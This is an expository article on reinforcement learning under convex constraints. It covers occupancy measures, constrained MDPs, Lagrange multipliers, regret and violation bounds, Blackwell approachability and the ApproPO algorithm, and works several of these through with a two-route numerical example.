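# Reinforcement learning under convex constraints: how algorithms are proved to learn and to comply

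## Constrained decision problems, convex target sets and no-regret learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that it does not know at the start. In the standard problem, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximise the expected total. A single number often captures the designer's wishes poorly. The designer of a delivery robot wants it to arrive soon, but may also want to cap the chance of a collision or keep the robot's driving close to that of a skilled human. Constrained reinforcement learning treats such wishes as constraints separate from the reward, so the agent maximises reward only among behaviours that keep the expected values of other quantities inside a specified set.

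The mathematical model comes from operations research, where, for example, the controller of a communication network has to trade throughput against delay. Eitan Altman worked out much of its theory in the 1990s. His *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) proved that, for discounted problems with countably many states, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal, and that a linear program finds it. Altman's method assumes the environment is known. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) and replaced the linear constraints with an arbitrary convex set.

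### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the environment by a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It earns a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on s and a. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, and a stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at every step.

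The sum of rewards over endless steps may not be finite, so the model must keep totals bounded. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) divide the interaction into episodes of H steps that all begin in the same state, and they let the policy vary with the step. Miryoosefi and colleagues instead multiply each quantity measured at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

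Without constraints, a known MDP is easy to solve. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the field, go through the classical argument. The best value V*(s) that any policy can attain from state s satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. The operation on the right brings any two candidate value functions closer together by a factor of at least γ, so repeating it converges to V* from any starting guess. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is then optimal. That policy is deterministic, and it is optimal from every state at once. Constraints can destroy both properties.

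### Occupancy measures

The tool that makes constraints tractable is a change of variables. Instead of the action probabilities one works with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define it for the discounted case as

x(s, a) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ · 1{the agent is in s and takes a at step t},

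where the sum runs over all steps t and 1{…} equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. In the episodic case Efroni and colleagues keep a separate table for each step h, whose entry qₕ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that step.

Visits cannot appear from nowhere. If β(s) is the probability that the process starts in s, every occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations

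Σₐ x(s, a) = β(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, with x(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). On the left stand the expected discounted visits to s. On the right stand the visits that begin in s plus the discounted visits that arrive there from a previous step. Adding the equations over all states shows that the entries of x sum to 1/(1 − γ). The episodic version has the same shape without γ: the probability of being in s at step h equals the probability of arriving there from step h − 1, and each step's table sums to 1.

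The converse holds as well, and the theory rests on it. Syed and colleagues prove that any x which solves the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, namely

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σᵦ x(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

To see why, let y(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over all actions a, so that x(s, a) = π(a | s) y(s). Substituting this into the flow equations gives a linear system in y alone, which the true visit frequencies of π also solve. Since γ is below 1, the system has only one solution, so y equals those frequencies. The formula for π divides by zero where y(s) = 0, but π never reaches those states, so its action probabilities there can be chosen arbitrarily.

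Expected reward is now a weighted sum, Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), and the same holds for any other quantity that accumulates step by step. Expected reward is generally not concave in the action probabilities, because an early choice changes how much every later choice matters. But it is linear in x, which ranges over a set defined by linear equations and inequalities. Belomestny and colleagues call this hidden convexity.

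### Mixed policies and the set of achievable measurements

Suppose that at each step the environment returns a vector of d measurements, either alongside a reward or in place of one. The measurements might include the fuel burnt, a 1 for a collision, and a 1 for entering a certain room. The measurement vector of a policy π, written z̄(π), contains the expected total of each measurement. It depends linearly on the policy's occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures form a convex set because any weighted average of two solutions of the flow equations is also a solution. The achievable measurement vectors therefore form a convex set, so if one policy attains the vector u and another attains v, every point on the segment between u and v is attainable.

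The simplest way to attain such a point is with a mixed policy, in which the agent draws one policy at random from a fixed list before the episode starts and follows it to the end. The mixed policy's measurement vector is the average of the listed policies' vectors, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. Syed and colleagues show how to replace a mixed policy with a single stationary randomised policy that has the same occupancy measure. They average the listed policies' occupancy measures using the same weights, then recover a policy from the average by the division above.

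Averaging the action probabilities directly does not work. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice, with the first turn recorded in the state. One policy always turns left, the other always turns right, and a fair coin chooses between them before each episode, so the agent goes left-left half the time and right-right half the time. If we average the two policies state by state, the agent in effect flips a new coin at each turn and goes left-right in a quarter of episodes, which neither policy does. The occupancy measures give the correct weights. Only the first policy reaches the state "has turned left", so the replacement policy follows it entirely in that state.

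Allowing policies to depend on the past would not enlarge the set of achievable vectors. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) restates a lemma of Feinberg and Rothblum that for any policy, including one that uses the whole history, the same division yields a stationary policy with an identical occupancy measure. The lemma covers absorbing MDPs, in which the process reaches a terminal region after a finite expected time.

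Computing the replacement requires the occupancy measures of the component policies, so in practice the transition probabilities must be known or estimated well. An algorithm without a model usually has to store the whole list of policies and draw from it. Equal occupancy measures also guarantee only equal expected totals. For example, if an episode has ten steps in a single state, a mixed policy that flips a coin once per episode to choose "always risky" or "never risky" concentrates all the risk in half of the episodes, whereas its replacement flips the coin at every step and spreads the risk over nearly all of them.

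The corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to the deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run average cost, assuming that every policy settles into a single recurrent class of states. A policy that randomises in a state it keeps visiting cannot be a corner, because its occupancy measure lies strictly between those of two policies that differ only in that state. A linear objective over a bounded polyhedron attains its maximum at a corner, which gives a second proof that an unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimum. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and only a few corners are needed. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies reproduces any achievable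 vector of d measurements, even with infinitely many states, provided that the time to absorption has uniformly small tails over all policies. For the constrained optimum, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, show that J + 1 deterministic policies are enough when there are J constraints, so a problem with one constraint needs at most two.

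### The constrained MDP as a linear program

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds to the reward a list of costs c₁, …, c_m and a limit τᵢ on the expected total of each. In terms of occupancy measures the problem reads:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
subject to Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ τᵢ for each i, and the flow equations with x ≥ 0.

The objective and constraints are linear in x, so any linear-programming solver can find an optimal occupancy measure. Dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state then gives the policy. Efroni and colleagues' episodic version has one unknown for each combination of state, action and step, so it is manageable for small tables but impractical for large state spaces.

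Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose optimal value equals that of the first. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes it out for the discounted CMDP, with constraints that require quantities to be large rather than small. For upper limits on costs the dual has one unknown W(s) per state and one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per constraint:

minimise Σ β(s) W(s) + Σ λᵢ τᵢ
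subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a.

Apart from the terms in λ, this is the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by an inequality. Once the multipliers are fixed, each unit of cost i reduces the reward by λᵢ, and W is the value function of an ordinary MDP with that adjusted reward. Lagrangian methods search for suitable multipliers, and the theorems about these methods rely on strong duality and on the Slater margin ρ, the largest slack that a single policy can leave in all constraints at once.

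The Bellman recursion no longer solves the problem once the constraint is added. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, point out that an optimal policy for a CMDP is in general optimal only from the initial state distribution. All states share one budget, so how much risk the agent should take in a given street depends on how much it expects to take everywhere else, including on branches that the current episode never visits. A backward recursion solves for one state at a time and cannot account for this dependence.

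### From linear limits to a convex target set

Miryoosefi and colleagues state the general problem, which they call the feasibility problem, as finding a mixed policy μ whose measurement vector z̄(μ) lies in a given convex target set C in d-dimensional space. This formulation does not single out a reward, but reward can be included as one more coordinate with a minimum requirement, and binary search can then find the highest attainable minimum. A CMDP is the special case in which C is defined by upper limits on single coordinates.

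The first example is a limit on crashes. One coordinate of the measurement is 1 at the step where the robot hits a rock and 0 otherwise. If an episode ends at the first hit and there is no discounting, the expected total of this coordinate is the probability of a crash, and C contains the vectors whose crash coordinate is at most, say, 0.2. With discounting, later crashes count for less, so the limit bounds a quantity smaller than the crash probability.

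To keep an agent close to an expert, the designer chooses a few features that matter for good behaviour, which for driving might be speed and distance to other cars. The designer then estimates the expert's expected feature totals from demonstrations and takes C to be a ball around that vector. Syed and colleagues instead require the apprentice to match or beat the expert on each of k known reward functions. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of these functions with unknown weights, so an apprentice that meets the requirement also matches or beats the expert on the true reward, whatever the weights are. These k constraints are linear, whereas the ball is convex but curved, so a CMDP with finitely many limits can only approximate it.

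A constraint on the diversity of visited states needs one coordinate per state, which records the share of time the agent spends there. The target set contains the distributions close to uniform, or those with entropy above a threshold; the latter set is also convex because entropy is concave. Miryoosefi and colleagues use such a constraint to make an agent explore a grid world, while also limiting path length and the chance of hitting a rock. The dimension d is then as large as the number of states, which affects the error bounds.

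Convexity excludes some reasonable requirements. For example, a policy that always uses the bridge and a policy that always uses the tunnel both satisfy "always use the bridge or always use the tunnel", but a mixture of the two does not. The target set also restricts only expectations.

### Two routes

A small example shows how the constraint, mixture and multiplier are related. In each episode, an agent chooses once between a safe route, with reward 0.2 and expected harm 0, and a fast route, with reward 1 and expected harm 0.5. Expected harm may not exceed 0.2.

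If the agent takes the fast route with probability w, expected harm is 0.5w and expected reward is 0.2 + 0.8w. The limit allows w up to 0.4, so the best policy takes the fast route 40% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.52. The achievable pairs of expected reward and harm form the segment from (0.2, 0) to (1, 0.5), and the limit cuts this segment at an interior point. The only deterministic policy within the limit is the safe route, with reward 0.2, so randomizing adds 0.32 per episode. Efroni and colleagues note more generally that a CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy.

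We can try to obtain the same behaviour from a single reward by subtracting a penalty of λ for each unit of harm. The safe route then scores 0.2 and the fast route scores 1 − 0.5λ.

| Price λ | Score, safe | Score, fast | Optimal choice | Reward earned | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | fast | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | fast | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | either, or any mixture | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.5 |
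| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | safe | 0.2 | 0 |

If the penalty is below 1.6, the agent always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. If it is above 1.6, the agent always takes the safe route and gives up most of the reward. At exactly 1.6, every mixture of the two routes scores 0.2. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the correct 40% mixture. No other way of scoring the two routes would either, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the two routes' scores and can never exceed the larger.

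Still, 1.6 is the correct multiplier, and it gives a proof that 0.52 is the best attainable reward. A policy's reward equals its score plus λ times its harm, so for any multiplier λ ≥ 0, a policy within the harm limit of 0.2 earns at most the best score plus 0.2λ. This upper bound is 0.7 at λ = 1, 0.6 at λ = 2, and 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52 at λ = 1.6, which the mixture reaches. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 would add 0.016.

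One fix is to reward randomness. Belomestny and colleagues note that an entropy bonus is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so an objective that includes one has a single optimum. But the bonus also shifts the optimum. With weight 0.1 on the entropy of the choice, a harm penalty of 1.6 yields an even split between the routes and harm of 0.25, which is above the limit. Reducing use of the fast route to 40% requires a penalty of about 1.68.

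### What a learner has to guarantee

So far, the environment has been known. A learner that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards and costs has to run policies to learn them, and some of those policies will be poor or harmful. Over K episodes it plays policies π₁, …, π_K, and theorems bound two running totals.

Regret is the sum over K episodes of V* − V(πₖ), where V(πₖ) is the expected reward of the policy used in episode k and V* is the expected reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Constraint violation is the sum over episodes of the expected cost minus the limit, for the constraint where this sum is largest. If both sums grow more slowly than K, their averages per episode tend to zero or below.

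Both sums allow cancellation. If a learner in the two-route problem takes the fast route in 40 of 100 episodes and the safe route in the other 60, the fast episodes exceed the limit by 0.3 each and the safe ones stay below it by 0.2 each, so the violation is 12 − 12 = 0. Regret is also zero, because the fast episodes' total gain over the benchmark of 0.52 equals the safe episodes' total shortfall. Yet 40 episodes broke the limit. Strong violation adds up only the excesses, so it is 12 here and grows in proportion to the number of episodes if the pattern continues. Efroni and colleagues define both the weak version, which allows cancellation, and the strong one. A bound on the strong total implies the same bound on the weak total, but not the reverse.

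Sample complexity measures how quickly a learner can produce a good policy, regardless of how it performs while learning. It is the number of episodes or transitions that suffices to find, with high probability, a policy whose reward and constraints are within ε of what is required. Brantley and colleagues derive such a bound from a regret bound. Their algorithm has average regret and average violation of order H²·⁵ S √A / √K, up to logarithmic factors and faster-vanishing terms, for S states, A actions and H steps. The mixed policy that draws uniformly from π₁, …, π_K has expected totals equal to the averages over the episodes, so the same bound applies to it. Setting the bound to ε and solving for K gives a number of episodes of order S² A H⁵ / ε². The argument holds even if violations in some episodes cancel against slack in others, since the mixture averages over the same episodes. However,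 the guarantee is for the mixture, and the last policy π_K may be far from meeting it.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

The algorithms that follow treat the constraint as an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game one player picks λ from a set Λ, the other picks u from a set U, and the second pays the first an amount g(λ, u). The λ-player wants the payment large and the u-player wants it small. Whoever moves second has the advantage of seeing the other's choice, so

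max over λ of min over u of g(λ, u) ≤ min over u of max over λ of g(λ, u).

The order makes no difference if both sets are convex and compact (closed and bounded) and g is concave in λ and convex in u. This is the minimax theorem, which Miryoosefi and colleagues take from von Neumann (1928) and Sion (1958). The number that both orders give is the value of the game, and each player has a strategy that guarantees it without knowing what the other will do.

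The two routes show why convexity matters. The agent tries to maximise reward − λ(harm − 0.2), while an opponent tries to minimise it by setting λ anywhere between 0 and 4. If the agent must announce a single route first, it can secure at most 0.2. When it announces the safe route, the opponent answers λ = 0 and the agent gets 0.2. When it announces the fast route, the opponent answers λ = 4 and the agent gets 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2. If the opponent must announce λ first, its best choice is λ = 1.6, which still lets the agent get 0.52. The gap between 0.2 and 0.52 depends purely on who moves first. If the agent can instead announce a mixture that takes the fast route 40% of the time, expected harm is exactly 0.2, the λ term vanishes, and the agent gets 0.52 against every λ. Mixing closes the gap because it makes the agent's set of choices convex.

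### Online gradient descent

The theorem guarantees that good strategies exist but gives no procedure for finding them. One general procedure is to play the game many times and let a player learn from the payments. In online convex optimisation, a learner picks a point λₜ in a convex set Λ in each round t = 1, …, T. Only then does it see a convex loss function ℓₜ, and it pays ℓₜ(λₜ). Its regret is the total it paid minus the total of the best single point in hindsight:

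Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(λₜ) − min over λ in Λ of Σ ℓₜ(λ).

A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T. This regret resembles the earlier regret over episodes, but it compares the learner with one fixed point, under losses that may change in every round.

Online gradient descent, due to Zinkevich (2003), is the no-regret learner that Miryoosefi and colleagues use in their analysis. After each round it takes a step of size η against the gradient of the loss just seen and, if that leads outside Λ, moves to the nearest point of Λ:

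λₜ₊₁ = the projection onto Λ of λₜ − η∇ℓₜ(λₜ).

If Λ has diameter at most D and no gradient is longer than G, the regret is at most DG√T. The proof follows the squared distance between λₜ and the best fixed point λ*. Write gₜ for the gradient in round t. Expanding the square, and using the fact that projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, gives

‖λₜ₊₁ − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λₜ − λ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(λₜ − λ*) + η²G².

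By convexity, gₜ·(λₜ − λ*) is at least ℓₜ(λₜ) − ℓₜ(λ*), the regret of round t. Each round therefore reduces the squared distance to λ* by at least 2η times its regret, minus η²G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, so summing over the T rounds bounds the total regret by D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG√T.

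In the two-route game, the opponent's λ ranges over an interval of length D = 4. The gradient of its loss is 0.2 minus the harm of the route taken, and its size never exceeds G = 0.3. The opponent's regret after T rounds is therefore at most 1.2√T, or an average of at most 0.12 per round after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many rounds, the same scaling as the 1/ε² of Brantley and colleagues.

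The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They need not be random or follow any pattern, and an opponent may even choose them after seeing λₜ. Miryoosefi and colleagues rely on this, because in their algorithm the other player answers each λₜ with a best response, the policy that is optimal for the scalar reward defined by λₜ. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can compute this policy.

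## Meeting a convex constraint by playing a zero-sum game

Miryoosefi and colleagues solve the feasibility problem with ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), an algorithm that runs the no-regret learner against the best-responding agent for T rounds. In each round, the learner sets a weight on each measurement, and the agent then uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to look for the policy that scores best under those weights. The algorithm outputs a mixed policy that draws uniformly from the T policies found. Most of the theory goes back to a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 for games with vector payoffs.

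### Blackwell's approachability theorem

In Blackwell's game, a player chooses x and an opponent chooses y, each from a convex compact set. The result is a payoff vector ℓ(x, y), which is linear in each choice when the other is fixed. The player wants the payoff to land in a closed convex set S.

The minimax theorem determines what a player can guarantee in one round when the payoff is a single number, but nothing similar holds for vector payoffs. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a small counterexample. The player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair (x, y), and S is the diagonal x = y. A player who saw y first could copy it, but no x fixed in advance works against every y. If the game is repeated and the player always copies the opponent's previous number, the averages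 of the two sequences differ by at most 1/T after T rounds, so the average payoff approaches the diagonal.

In the general case, Blackwell's theorem shows that the player can drive the average payoff to S, whatever the opponent does, if and only if every y has some reply x with ℓ(x, y) in S. The condition is necessary because the opponent could otherwise keep playing a y that has no such reply.

To see that it is also sufficient, take any half-space that contains S, and let u be the normal of its boundary plane. The number u · ℓ(x, y) defines an ordinary scalar game. Every y has a reply that keeps the payoff inside the half-space, so by the minimax theorem a single x does so against every y. The player cannot stay inside all such half-spaces at once, but can pick the one that matters most at the moment. Blackwell's strategy finds the point p of S nearest to the current average payoff. It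 then plays an x that keeps the next payoff on S's side of the plane through p, perpendicular to the line from p to the average. Write dₜ for the distance to S after t rounds, and suppose no payoff vector is longer than L. Since the next payoff pulls the average back towards the plane, expanding the square gives

(t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + 4L².

Summing over T rounds gives d_T ≤ 2L/√T, the rate that Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) state for this strategy in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that the projection onto S often makes the strategy too computationally demanding, and that the strategy is not guaranteed to converge at the best possible rate.

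### The equivalence with no-regret learning

Abernethy and colleagues replace Blackwell's choice of plane with an arbitrary no-regret learner. Suppose S is a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers. In each round, the learner proposes a direction θₜ whose half-space {z : θₜ · z ≤ 0} contains S. The player then chooses xₜ so that ℓ(xₜ, y) lies in that half-space for every y. The learner's loss for any direction θ is −θ · ℓ(xₜ, yₜ). The distance of the average payoff from S is at most the learner's average regret. For a bounded S that is not a cone, the bound is multiplied by one plus the length of the longest vector in S.

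A method for approaching a target set can also be converted into a no-regret learner. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses a point x from a bounded convex set K, then sees a vector f and incurs the loss f · x. Define a game with payoff vector (f · x, −f), and let the target contain every vector whose inner product with (1, x′) is at most zero for all x′ in K. That inner product equals f · x − f · x′, the regret against x′. The average payoff therefore lies in the target exactly when no fixed x′ in K would have had a lower average loss, so any method for approaching the target is a no-regret learner.

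ApproPO needs only the conversion from learning to approachability. Its case is easy because an MDP's transition probabilities do not change in response to the agent, so there is no opponent. Blackwell's condition then requires only that some mixed policy meet the constraint. Finding such a policy is still hard, because there are a vast number of candidates and the only tool available is a method for maximising a scalar reward.

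### Distance as a maximum over weights

The game needs a payoff that measures how far a policy is from the target set C. Assume again that C is a convex cone. Its polar cone C° contains the vectors λ with λ · x ≤ 0 for every x in C. If C is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate, for instance, C° is the set with no negative coordinate. For any point x,

dist(x, C) = max of λ · x over all λ in C° with length at most 1.

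Abernethy and colleagues prove this using p, the point of C closest to x. The difference x − p is perpendicular to p and has a non-positive inner product with every point of C, so it lies in C°. Any admissible λ satisfies λ · p ≤ 0, so λ · x ≤ λ · (x − p) ≤ ‖x − p‖, which is the distance from x to C. Equality holds for λ = (x − p)/‖x − p‖ when x is outside C, and for λ = 0 when x is in C.

Let Λ be the set of admissible weights, the part of C° inside the unit ball. To find the mixed policy closest to C, the agent has to solve

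min over μ of max over λ in Λ of λ · z̄(μ),

which is a zero-sum game. One player picks weights that expose the worst violation, and the agent picks a mixed policy that keeps the weighted total low. Both sets are convex and compact and the payment is linear in each choice, so the order of play does not affect the value v. Here v is the smallest distance from C that any mixed policy can achieve, and it is zero if the problem is feasible.

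Once λ is fixed, the agent faces a standard reinforcement learning problem. The payment is linear in the probabilities of the mixture, so some single policy is as good as any mixture. Minimising λ · z̄(π) is the same as maximising the expected total of the scalar reward −λ · z, where z is the measurement at each step. The best-response oracle is a subroutine that takes λ and returns a policy that maximises this total.

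### Why average play solves the game

Miryoosefi and colleagues use a theorem from Freund and Schapire (1999) to solve a zero-sum game approximately through repeated play. Let the learner's payoff g(λ, u) be any function that is concave in λ and convex in u. In round t, the learner picks λₜ, the other player answers with the uₜ that minimises g(λₜ, u), and the learner takes −g(λ, uₜ) as its loss function. Let λ̄ and ū be the players' average plays, δ the learner's average regret, and v the value of the game. Then g(λ, ū) is at most v + δ for every λ, and g(λ̄, u) is at least v − δ for every u.

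The proof starts from the average payment actually made.

1. (1/T) Σ g(λₜ, uₜ) = (1/T) Σ min over u of g(λₜ, u), because each uₜ is a best response.
2. This is at most the minimum over u of (1/T) Σ g(λₜ, u), because one u for all rounds cannot beat a separate u for each.
3. That is at most the minimum over u of g(λ̄, u), because g is concave in λ.
4. And that is at most v, the largest value such a minimum can take.

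The learner's regret supplies the other half.

5. By the definition of regret, the average payment plus δ equals the maximum over λ of (1/T) Σ g(λ, uₜ), which is what the best fixed λ would have earned.
6. That maximum is at least the maximum over λ of g(λ, ū), because g is convex in u.

Lines 4 to 6 together show that g(λ, ū) is at most v + δ for every λ. By line 3, the minimum over u of g(λ̄, u) is at least the average payoff, which by lines 5 and 6 is at least max over λ of g(λ, ū) − δ. That maximum is at least v, whatever ū is, so g(λ̄, u) is at least v − δ for every u.

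In ApproPO, uₜ is the measurement vector of the policy πₜ, and ū is the measurement vector of the mixture μ̄ that draws uniformly from π₁, …, π_T. The maximum payoff over λ against ū equals the distance from ū to C. The theorem therefore guarantees that this distance is within δ of the smallest attainable, and δ tends to zero as T grows because the learner's average regret does.

### The algorithm and its error bound

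Solvers are inexact in practice, and a learner without a model has to estimate measurement vectors from sample episodes. ApproPO allows for both sources of error. Each round has three steps.

- Run the solver on the reward −λₜ · z. It returns a policy πₜ whose expected total is within ε₀ of the best.
- Estimate z̄(πₜ) by a vector ẑₜ that is at most ε₁ away from it.
- Move the weights to λₜ₊₁ = the projection onto Λ of λₜ + ηẑₜ.

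The last line is online gradient descent, since the loss −λ · ẑₜ has gradient −ẑₜ. If a measurement is too high, its weight increases, so reducing it matters more in choosing the next policy. The algorithm can project a point x onto Λ using only a projection onto C. It subtracts from x its nearest point in C, then shrinks the result to length 1 if it is longer.

Suppose that no single measurement is longer than B. With step size η = 1/((B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)√T), the theorem of Miryoosefi and colleagues gives

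dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ v + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The proof is the averaging argument with the errors carried along:

dist(z̄(μ̄), C) = max over λ of λ · (1/T) Σ z̄(πₜ)
≤ max over λ of λ · (1/T) Σ ẑₜ + ε₁
= (1/T) Σ λₜ · ẑₜ + Regret/T + ε₁
≤ (1/T) Σ λₜ · z̄(πₜ) + Regret/T + 2ε₁
≤ v + ε₀ + Regret/T + 2ε₁.

The estimation error enters twice, once when estimates replace the true vectors in the distance and again when the true vectors replace the estimates so that the solver's guarantee applies. The solver's error enters in the last line, where an exact best response would give a payoff of at most v. The remaining term is the learner's average regret. Vectors of discounted totals have length at most B/(1 − γ), so gradients have length at most B/(1 − γ) + ε₁. For B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the regret term is about 100/√T, and reducing it to 1, or 1% of the largest possible total, takes 10,000 rounds.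 The number of measurements matters only insofar as extra coordinates lengthen the vectors or make them harder to estimate.

The published proof wrongly takes the diameter of Λ to be at most 1. For limits on two costs, Λ is a quarter disc with diameter √2, and in general the diameter can reach 2. The bound still holds if the weights start at zero, because the regret proof uses only the distance from the starting point to the best fixed λ, and no point of Λ is more than 1 from the origin. With an arbitrary start, the regret term grows by a factor of at most 2.5.

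### The two routes, round by round

We can add a minimum reward of 0.5 to the two-route example (safe: reward 0.2, harm 0; fast: reward 1, harm 0.5), which already limits harm to 0.2. Each route then becomes a pair (harm − 0.2, 0.5 − reward), which is (−0.2, 0.3) for the safe route and (0.3, −0.5) for the fast one. The constraint is now that the average pair has no positive coordinate, and the set of such pairs is a cone. Each route alone breaks one requirement, but a mixture meets both if it takes the fast route between 37.5% and 40% of the time.

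Let the weights on harm and reward start at (0, 1), with step size 0.5. The agent picks the route with the lower weighted total.

| Round | Weight on harm | Weight on reward | Total, safe | Total, fast | Choice | Average harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | −0.500 | fast | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.195 | −0.330 | fast | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.090 | −0.160 | fast | 0.50 |
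| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.015 | 0.010 | safe | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.050 | −0.095 | fast | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.055 | 0.075 | safe | 0.33 |

The agent takes the fast route whenever the weight on harm is less than 1.6 times the weight on reward, where 1.6 is the multiplier found earlier for this problem. The algorithm keeps moving the ratio of the two weights above and below 1.6 without settling there, which produces the mixture of routes that no fixed multiplier could produce.

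After 10 rounds the agent has taken the fast route 6 times, and the mixture has harm 0.30 and reward 0.68. After 100 rounds it has taken the fast route 41 times, and the mixture has harm 0.205 and reward 0.528. From round 34 on, the agent's choices repeat every five rounds, with the fast route taken twice in each cycle, so the mixture's harm tends to 0.2.

The algorithm converges faster in this run than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem's worst-case bound must also cover harder problems. The weight on harm never reaches zero and the pair of weights stays inside the unit ball, so after T rounds the weight on harm equals 0.5 times the total excess harm. That weight never exceeds 0.55, so the average excess is at most 1.1/T. At T = 100 the average excess is 0.005, while the theorem's regret term, calculated with the theorem's step size and weights that start at zero, is 0.058.

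### Target sets that are not cones

Subtracting the limits turns any list of upper limits into a cone, as it did here, but shifting a ball around an expert's behaviour cannot make it a cone. For such sets, Miryoosefi and colleagues adapt a construction by Abernethy and colleagues that adds a dimension. They append a coordinate with the constant value κ to every measurement vector and every point of C, and take all non-negative multiples of the extended points as the new target. This new target is a cone with its tip at the origin, and its slice at height κ is the old target.

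This changes distances slightly. The distance to C runs horizontally within the slice, whereas the shortest path to the cone meets its slanted side at a right angle and is therefore shorter, by a factor that depends on how far the side leans. By similar triangles, the distance to C is at most √(M² + κ²)/κ times the distance to the cone, where M is the length of the longest vector in C. If the designer picks a tolerance δ and sets κ = M/√(2δ), this factor is √(1 + 2δ), which is less than 1 + δ. The error bound for the original set is then 1 + δ times the bound for cones, with B + κ in place of B. A larger κ reduces the distortion but lengthens the vectors and slows the learning. For M = 1, κ = 5 keeps the distortion to at most 2%.

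Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, avoids the extra dimension. For any closed convex set S,

dist(x, S) = max of w · x − h(w) over all w of length at most 1, where h(w) is the largest value of w · s over s in S.

The learner now adjusts w under the loss h(w) − w · x, which is convex but no longer linear. For a cone, h(w) is zero on the polar cone and infinite elsewhere, which recovers the earlier formula. Shimkin works with games against an opponent, but the formula carries over easily to ApproPO. The agent's best response stays the same because h(w) does not depend on the policy. The bound also no longer contains κ.

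### Settling for a good enough policy

The feasibility problem does not require finding the best policy in every round. If some mixed policy μ* has its measurement vector in C, then λ · z̄(μ*) ≤ 0 for every admissible λ, so at least one single policy has a total reward of 0 or more under the reward −λ · z. A positive-response oracle only has to find a policy with a total reward of at least −ε₀ whenever a policy with a non-negative total exists. Using this oracle gives the same error bound with v = 0.

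The weaker oracle also lets the algorithm detect infeasible problems. If λₜ · ẑₜ ever exceeds ε₀ + ε₁, every policy has a positive total under λₜ. The weights λₜ therefore prove that the problem is infeasible, and the algorithm reports this. Suppose we raise the required reward in the two-route example to 0.6. The pairs become (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.4), and under the weights (0.8, 0.5) both routes have a total of 0.04. Every mixture then also has a total of 0.04, but a mixture that met both requirements would have a total of at most 0. The test can miss a problem that is only slightly infeasible, because the algorithm may instead return a mixture that lies outside C but within the error bound.

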